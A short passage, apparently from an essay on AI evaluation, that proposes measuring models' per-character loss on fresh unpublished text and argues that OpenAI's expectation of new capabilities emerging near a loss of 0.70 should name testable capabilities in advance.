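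An outside organisation could fix some of this by collecting new, unpublished writing from many fields and measuring each model's total penalty per character on it. Measuring per character would remove the effect of different tokenizers. If models whose added training data was mostly code also became better at predicting doctors' notes, that would be some evidence of general improvement.

Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Because Pachocki named no capabilities, almost any surprising result at that level could seem to confirm his expectation. OpenAI could make the expectation testable by naming a few capabilities, and a test for each, before it trains a model that reaches 0.70.
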